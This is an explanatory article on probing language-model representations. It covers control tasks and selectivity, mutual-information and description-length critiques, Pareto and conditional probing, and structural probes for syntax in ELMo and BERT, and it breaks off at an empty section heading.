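# Control Tasks and the Debate over Probing Language Models

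## How control tasks test a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the internal vectors of a neural network. Probing became a common way to study language models in the second half of the 2010s, when networks with opaque internal vectors replaced systems built on hand-made linguistic features. A probe that predicts parts of speech accurately doesn't prove that the network has encoded them, because some of the accuracy may come from what the probe learned from its labeled training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to gauge how much of the accuracy could come from the probe's own learning.

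### Representations, probes and ELMo

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a new vector for that word at every layer. The vector at a given layer is the word's representation there. To probe these representations, a researcher freezes the network, runs annotated text through it and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the annotations from the resulting vectors. The probe's performance is measured by its accuracy on sentences outside the training set. A linear probe scores each label by a weighted sum of the vector's entries. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers between the vector and the labels, so it can also learn non-linear rules.

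A word type is a word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. Ignoring capitals, "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types.

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, which *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the year before. ELMo combines two language models, one that predicts each next word from left to right and one that predicts each previous word from right to left. Each has two layers of LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, on top of a layer that builds a vector for each word from its characters. Older word embeddings gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared, whereas ELMo's vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, so in principle it can reflect the word's role there.

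Two early probing papers appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. In *What's in an Embedding?* (2015), Köhn trained linear classifiers on fixed word embeddings in seven languages. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed the hidden states of a machine translation system.

The success of such a probe doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned the task. If the representations preserve all the information in the sentence, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the vectors that it could have learned from the words. Hewitt (2019), in the essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

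A probe can get close to a good score on part-of-speech tagging just by identifying each word and memorizing its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that guessing each word's most common tag is right 89.9% of the time on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences annotated by hand for grammar.

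### The untrained network as a baseline

An older check is to probe a network that has never been trained. Zhang and Bowman trained the same MLP probe on vectors from an LSTM with random weights and on vectors from networks trained for language modeling, translation and other tasks. When trained on all the available tagged sentences, the probe reached about 93.7% accuracy on the untrained network and about 97% on the best language model, a small gap given how much the two networks differ.

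The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened when Zhang and Bowman gave the probe only 1% of its training sentences. Accuracy on the untrained network fell to about 74.5%, below the 81.8% achieved by guessing each word's most common tag in the same reduced data. Accuracy on the best trained network stayed near 95%. They suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe was memorizing combinations of nearby words and their tags. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single vector. The classifiers did better with the untrained network's vectors than with those of any trained network.

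An untrained baseline shows how much accuracy a probe can get from the network's architecture before any training, and a trained network that beats it has gained something from training. But the baseline is only indirect evidence about the probe. As Hewitt points out, it does not measure how many decisions the probe can make on its own, regardless of what linguistic information the vectors contain. Measuring that requires a task on which the probe has to do all the learning itself.

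### Building a control task

A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as the real task, but the labels carry no linguistic information. For English part-of-speech tagging, which uses 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang number the labels 1 to 45 and draw one at random for each word type in the vocabulary. They give that label to every token of the type, regardless of its role in the sentence. They then train a new probe, of the same design as the real one, to predict these labels from the same vectors.

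Take two invented sentences, "The dogs chase the ball" and "The chase tired the dogs", and suppose that the random draw came out like this:

| Word type | Control label | Real tag in the first sentence | Real tag in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 17 | determiner | determiner |
| dogs | 3 | plural noun | plural noun |
| chase | 31 | present-tense verb | singular noun |
| ball | 8 | singular noun | (absent) |
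| tired | 22 | (absent) | past-tense verb |

The control labels are then 17, 3, 31, 17, 8 for the first sentence and 17, 31, 22, 17, 3 for the second. "Chase" changes from verb to noun but keeps the control label 31. Context therefore helps a probe on the real task, where a word's label can change with usage, but not on the control task, where the label depends only on the word.

The researcher draws the control labels at random, and ELMo is trained without them, so no representation can encode them in advance. To get a control label right on new text, other than by luck, the probe must identify the word type from the vector and output the label it learned for that type during training. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the representation too, because the task is easier when word identity is easy to read from the vectors. This matters when researchers compare ELMo's layers.

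Even a perfect memorizer cannot score 100% on the control task, because some words in the test text never occurred in training. If $s$ is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the ceiling is

$$s + (1-s)\,c.$$

Train on the first sentence above and test on the second, and four of the five test tokens have familiar types. "Tired" is new. If all 45 labels are equally likely, the best expected score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/45, or about 80.4%. (In the actual experiments Hewitt and Liang drew labels in proportion to how often the real tags occur, so that common labels stay common, though they say that the exact distribution is not crucial.)

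Selectivity is then a subtraction:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation, because the probe can memorize many arbitrary labels.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, where the real task is to find the other word in the sentence that each word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attaches every token of that type to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

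### Why the label belongs to the word type

If a control task drew a new random label for every token, a probe could memorize the training labels but would have no way to predict the test labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the equivalent experiment with images in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. One of these networks, Inception, fitted the training labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on the test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

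When every example has its own random label, the training labels are unrelated to the test labels, so no probe of any size can beat chance on held-out data. Such a task would not measure memorization if it were used as a control, because a huge MLP and a tiny linear probe would get the same score. Subtracting that score from every probe's accuracy would add no information.

Accuracy on the training set would also reveal memorization, but it measures a general capacity to fit noise. The shortcut that inflates a part-of-speech score is more specific, since the probe learns something about a word in one sentence and reuses it in another. Giving each word type a fixed, random label lets the probe use this shortcut but prevents it from using linguistic properties to predict the label. Hewitt and Liang describe the design as structure plus randomness. The structure lets the probe apply what it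 has memorized to new text, and the randomness means that only the probe can have learned it.

The distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one built by assigning random labels to inputs, but does not specify what each label is attached to. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies selectivity to small synthetic tasks, with control labels shuffled across whole sequences. On one of them, parity (whether a running count is odd or even), average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%, while the real probes scored 99.97% or more. These results are good evidence that the real scores do not come from position in the sequence or from a leak in the procedure. They are a poor guide to the probe's capacity, because a far larger probe should also score near 50% on the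 control task.

If a probe's likely shortcut is something other than word identity, the random labels should depend on that instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns probes that predict success or failure from a model's hidden states. Such a probe could work out a state's position and predict the usual success rate there. One control in the paper therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures when position is held fixed. It seems right to run both controls, since they test different things.

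Belinkov (2021) observes in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. One reason is that whole sentences rarely recur. If each distinct sentence had its own random label, $s$ in the formula for the ceiling would be close to zero, and accuracy on the control task would fall to chance.

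### Hewitt and Liang's comparison of probes

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks and their controls on ELMo's first layer, using the Penn Treebank. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe takes the place of a linear one and scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of entries from their two vectors. The MLPs below have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
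|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large MLP probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but the two differ sharply on the control task. The MLP can memorize random labels for most of the vocabulary, so its extra capacity could easily account for its small advantage on the real task. The linear probe also memorizes some random labels, reaching 71.2% accuracy on the control task.

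Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by about 12 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are much bigger than the real task requires. They also forced the linear probe's weights through a 10-dimensional bottleneck and got 97.0% on the real task and 64.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of 33.0.

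That last probe makes a useful comparison with the small MLP. Both squeeze the vector down to ten numbers and compute 45 scores from those, with the same number of weights (biases aside). The one difference is that the MLP sets negative values among the ten to zero before going on. Yet its control accuracy is 80.6%, against 64.0%. So the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a probe can memorize, and a single non-linear step makes a large difference. (This takes the hidden size from the caption to the results, which has 10 units for the MLP; one sentence in the paper's text has 45.)

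The dependency figures need more care, partly because the paper misstates one of them. In the text, Hewitt and Liang give the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their results table lists it as 6.6. The 16.7 belongs to the bilinear probe trained with dropout, which scored 90.4% on the real task and 73.7% on the control. The default bilinear probe is still more selective than the default MLP, but by about 7 points rather than 17.

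A selectivity below zero means that the MLP learned the arbitrary attachments slightly better than the real ones. This can happen even if ELMo encodes syntax, because the control requires only the word's identity and one of three simple rules, while the real task requires the grammar of the sentence. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also found negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the tree and the length of its dependency link, when they ran linear probes on two Pythia models. The sign depends on how hard the real task is relative to its control. For the same reason, a probe with a selectivity of 6.6 on dependency edges is not necessarily worse than one with 26.0 on parts of speech.

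### Which limits on a probe help

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restraining a probe, with uneven results. A smaller hidden layer helped on both tasks, with 10 units working well for parts of speech and 50 for dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity, especially on dependency edges, though only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, but on dependency edges it reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, did little for parts of speech but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

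Surprisingly, dropout, the most popular regularization method among probing researchers, did not reliably raise selectivity for MLP probes. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step and is used to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. At a rate of 0.4, selectivity on parts of speech fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. A probe that has memorized the control task's label for each word type still generalizes to new sentences containing those words, so a method aimed at generalization does not necessarily discourage memorization.

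The bilinear probe is the exception to Hewitt and Liang's remark that well-chosen settings beat dropout in all cases. Dropout raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%. The version they picked by hand, which used weight decay, was a little more accurate at 91.0% but reached a selectivity of only 7.9.

Linear probes are not always the right choice. With default settings, MLPs predicted dependency edges more accurately than the bilinear probe, at 92.3% with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two. After tuning for selectivity, the MLP with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe, 92.8% to 91.0%, but the MLP with one fell to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract. They accept that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP to extract it, since the most selective probe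 may miss it. Pimentel and colleagues later went much further and argued for using the strongest probe available.

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tagging and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but worse on names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where they tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun and the linear probes mostly did not. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP detects a plural ending and a proper name separately and combines them, producing a distinction that the representation itself may not make. If they are right, memorizing word types is only one way a probe can add to what the representation encodes, and the control task measures only memorization.

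Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to untrained baselines, useful for building intuition about how much a probe can do by itself and for putting its accuracy in context. They set no threshold above which a probe becomes trustworthy. There is reason to be wary of the stronger reading in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high selectivity indicates a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property.

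## How strong a probe should be, and how to score it

Probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found this too, but on selectivity the order was reversed. They also probed an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
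|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity explains the conflict over which layer better represents part of speech. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily tell which word it has been given, and the word alone is a strong clue to the tag. This easier access may explain layer 1's lead of 0.6 points.

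The control task supports part of that explanation. The linear probe's control accuracy is 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2, so word identity is easier to read from layer 1. But this doesn't prove that word identity accounts for the probe's extra 0.6 points on the real task.

The untrained network makes a similar point. With an MLP probe, layer 2 is 0.1 points less accurate than the untrained LSTM, as if training had added nothing. Yet control accuracy is 95.5% on the untrained network and 88.2% on layer 2, which suggests that the probe on layer 2 relies less on word identity. (Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with every probe on both of their tasks. Their own table has an exception: on dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.)

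### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too strong. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, or how much knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$. Writing $H$ for uncertainty in bits (entropy),

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

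The last term depends on the true probability $p$ of each tag given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$ instead. Its average loss on new text, the cross-entropy, is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)].$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is never negative. The probe's loss can therefore only overstate the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

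$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to multilingual BERT, a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) that computes each word's vector using the words on both sides of it. For English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits and their best probe reduced it to 0.23, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 would have shown only that they carry at least 3.11 bits. The probe with the lowest loss always gives the most accurate estimate, however large the probe is.

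The same reasoning leads to an awkward result. Processing data cannot add information about anything, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so they cannot carry more information about the tags than $S$ does. Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Then some function, BERT⁻¹, recovers the sentence from them, and the inequality applies a second time:

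$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends are equal, so the middle must equal them too. BERT's vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. The same argument applies to an untrained network and to both layers of ELMo, as long as different sentences get different vectors. The two ELMo layers then have the same mutual information with parts of speech, whatever probe is used.

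Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. This is plausible but not a proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later gave a proof for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. They showed that different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one over the random starting weights, even after training. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof does not cover BERT or ELMo. In a decoder-only model, each word's vector also depends only on the text up to that word, so it cannot carry what later words reveal about the tag.

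To separate the contribution of context from that of the word, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function, $\mathbf{c}$, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word type. The gain is

$$I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

If the fixed vectors identify the word and the probes are perfect, the gain is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the tag once the word is known, which is a property of the language, not of BERT.

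Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. BERT beat fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, on part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty (in Korean). In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, so the probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a formal measure of how easy information is to extract. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by no more than about 12%.

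### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also criticize the control task. It gives each word type a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, so a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task as well as anything can. Selectivity also penalizes memorization, although learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

The objection that a lookup table could solve the control task is weak, since Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only memorization would solve it. The task's lack of ambiguity is a more serious problem, because a probe never needs context to solve it. The task therefore cannot measure how well the probe memorizes combinations of nearby words, which Zhang and Bowman suspected their probes were doing.

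Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation encodes and what the probe has learned. They rearrange the loss as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)].$$

A probe's loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. If both ELMo layers carry the same mutual information, any difference in loss between them comes entirely from the KL term, which depends on how closely a particular probe can match the true probabilities with the training data it has.

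Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' gain rank probes similarly. When both use cross-entropy, their errors have almost the same form, the difference between a KL term for the real task and one for the control. The experimental evidence is much weaker. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching a single criterion from accuracy to cross-entropy gives correlations that are just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low don't show that the two criteria would pick the same probe. If anything, the low correlations within a single criterion suggest that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters a great deal.

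### Description length

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020) propose a score that does in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Their score is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. One way to calculate it is with an online code. Alice has the vectors and the labels, and Bob has only the vectors. They agree in advance on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure.

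1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the words without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels. They use the same seed and data, so their probes are identical and Alice never has to send the weights.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6.
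4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has every label.

Number the blocks from 1 to $M$, with $n$ labels in the first, and let $q_b$ be the probability estimates of the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. The total is

$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

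where $x_j$ is the vector of word $j$ and $y_j$ is its label. The code is short if the probe learns accurate rules from few examples. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and saves bits on weights that need little precision.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

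| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags. This makes sense because the word completely determines its control label but leaves some real tags ambiguous. The control labels still take far more bits to encode, since a probe has to learn them word by word, while real tags follow patterns that many words share. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control.

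On the real task, layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2, at 85 kbits against 103. This result was stable across five random seeds, whereas layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

This result seems to conflict with the one from selectivity mainly because selectivity subtracts the control score and code length does not. Subtracting the real task's code length from the control task's gives 385 kbits on layer 1 and 509 on layer 2, which puts layer 2 ahead again. The shorter code on layer 1 also doesn't rule out Hewitt and Liang's explanation, because easy access to word identity would help a probe learn real tags quickly too.

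Pimentel later moved toward measures that depend on the amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that mutual information assumes knowledge of the true probabilities. They instead measure the information an agent can extract after seeing a given number of labeled examples. Under this definition, processing the input can add information, and a representation can even make predictions worse. With very little data, the agent overfit to BERT's long vectors and did worse than when it ignored them.

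### Accuracy against complexity

Choosing whichever representation works best with a very simple probe fails because it would rank a plain list of words above BERT for representing part of speech. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) restricted linear probes by penalizing the size of their weight matrix. Under the tightest limits, the best representation for tagging was a one-hot encoding, which represents each word type as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's position. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, and nothing makes that identity easier to read than a one-hot vector.

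They propose training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under this frontier within a fixed range of complexity, called the Pareto hypervolume, is the representation's overall score.

Part-of-speech tagging remained a poor test even with the frontier. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in the linear experiments. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since looking up each word's tag in the training data already gets 86% right in English. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must find each word's grammatical head, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT led in four of the five languages and was slightly behind fastText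 in Marathi.

They did not test ELMo, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probes allow a rough comparison of its layers 1 and 2. With control accuracy as the measure of complexity, the layer 1 probe is more accurate and the layer 2 probe is simpler, so neither is better on both measures.

*Pareto Probing* also raises an objection to description length. The number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumed in advance to be likely, so a different assumption could favor a different probe. The online code avoids an explicit assumption about the weights, but it still depends on the probe's design and training.

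### Usable information and conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use the example of an encrypted document to answer the mutual-information argument. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the document's topic as the readable text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the readable text is far more useful. BERT may likewise make a sentence's grammar easier to extract without adding any information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that searching for syntax in the vectors makes little sense.

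They use a quantity from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), called V-information or usable information. The researcher first chooses a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve, and

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

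If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can increase usable information by putting a property into a form that probes in the family can read.

The usual way to allow for word identity is to probe a baseline representation $B$, here ELMo's word vectors, and subtract its score from that of the contextual representation $\phi(X)$. But imagine a representation that encodes the tag only where the word leaves it ambiguous. Its score would fall below the baseline's, even though it adds exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

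$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]).$$

The brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros take the place of the representation. If the performance score is the negative of the loss, the difference estimates how much usable information the representation adds to the baseline.

This is a direct test of Hewitt and Liang's explanation. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on both ELMo layers and compared ordinary subtraction with conditional probing, in bits:

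| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

On fine-grained tags, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01, which is small enough for rounding to matter. Most of layer 1's advantage therefore came from information already in the word vectors, much as Hewitt and Liang had guessed. On dependency labels, the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13, so layer 1 keeps most of its lead. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

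Conditional gains can still mislead when compared across datasets, because the maximum possible gain can change too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data with relatively more sampling noise. The conditional gain for one statistic fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the most that any representation could have added to the baseline also fell, from an estimated 0.62 to 0.33, and the model captured about 95% of it both times. Dividing by this maximum would not change the order of ELMo's two layers, because they process the same text.

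### Choosing the family of probes

Usable information depends on the family of probes, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same design as the part of the model that reads the vectors. Their probe for syntax copies an attention head, the component through which a transformer combines information from different words. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the parse tree from BERT, while a more restricted version, modeled on earlier syntax probes, extracted only 23. In ELMo, layer 2 feeds a linear output layer and would need a linear probe, while layer 1 feeds another LSTM and would need an LSTM-like probe, so the principle would not produce a single score for comparing the two layers.

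Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical argument for simple probes. Under mild conditions, the final vectors of two models with identical outputs can differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to detect the same properties before and after such a change. They prove that, among finite-dimensional families closed under addition and scaling, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement, with linear probes being the degree-one case. On a test of agreement between words, a degree-two probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points on AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

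The proof is a weaker argument against MLPs than it may appear. An MLP's first layer can absorb an affine change, so MLPs of a fixed size also pass the stability test. The theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks is generally a larger network.

### Which ELMo layer is better?

The answer depends on what a researcher wants to know about the layers:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | What it compares |
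|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | How well a linear probe can tag words |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | Tagging accuracy relative to memorizing random labels |
| Mutual information | equal | equal | What a reader with unlimited computation could learn |
| Variational code (kbits, lower is better) | 85 | 103 | How compactly a probe can describe the tags |
| Conditional usable information (bits) | 0.21 | 0.20 | What a linear probe gains beyond the word vector |

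Layer 1 is the better choice for building a tagger. Conditional probing is the most relevant measure of how much each layer has learned about part of speech from context, and the two layers score nearly the same on it.

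## Structural probes, and whether models use what a probe finds

Part-of-speech tags describe words one at a time, but grammar also links the words of a sentence to each other. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to the word it grammatically depends on. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "was" is linked to "chef", even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food". Knowing that the chef was out of food matters for guessing what happens next in the story.

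### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a linear map could reveal whole syntax trees in a model's vectors. They used the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of edges on the path between them.

Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each word's vector $h$ to a new vector $Bh$. The predicted tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their mapped vectors, and training adjusts $B$ to bring the predictions close to the true distances $d_{ij}$:

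$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{ij} - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \,\Big|.$$

The outer sum runs over the annotated sentences $s$, and the same $B$ is used for all of them. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum.

The last step is to find the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the predictions are exact, this is the true tree, but without the direction of each link.

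It may seem odd to square the distances. Take "Maria gave Tom books", in which the other three words all depend on the verb, and suppose that $B$ maps the words to these points:

| Word | Mapped vector |
|---|---|
| gave | (0, 0, 0) |
| Maria | (1, 0, 0) |
| Tom | (0, 1, 0) |
| books | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distance from the verb to each dependent is 1, and between any two dependents it is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the tree. No placement of the points makes ordinary distances match this tree. For "Maria" and "Tom" to be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from each other, they must lie on a straight line through the verb, on opposite sides of it. "Books" must also lie opposite "Maria", which puts it at the same point as "Tom" instead of 2 away.

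The same construction works for any tree. Start at the root and place each new word one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all those used so far. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of edges between them. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ directions, which fits with Hewitt and Manning's finding that mapping to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain. (They chose squared distances simply because they worked better in practice.)

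The main score is UUAS, the undirected unlabeled attachment score, which is the share of the true tree's edges that appear in the predicted tree. Hewitt and Manning also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. On the Penn Treebank they found:

| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
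| Weighted average of the sentence's word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The untrained LSTM is the most useful comparison, and BERT-large beats it by 22.7 points. A second structural probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its mapped vector. It correctly identifies the sentence's root 90.1% of the time on BERT-large's layer 16 and 64.4% of the time on the untrained LSTM.

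### Are the trees embedded in the vectors?

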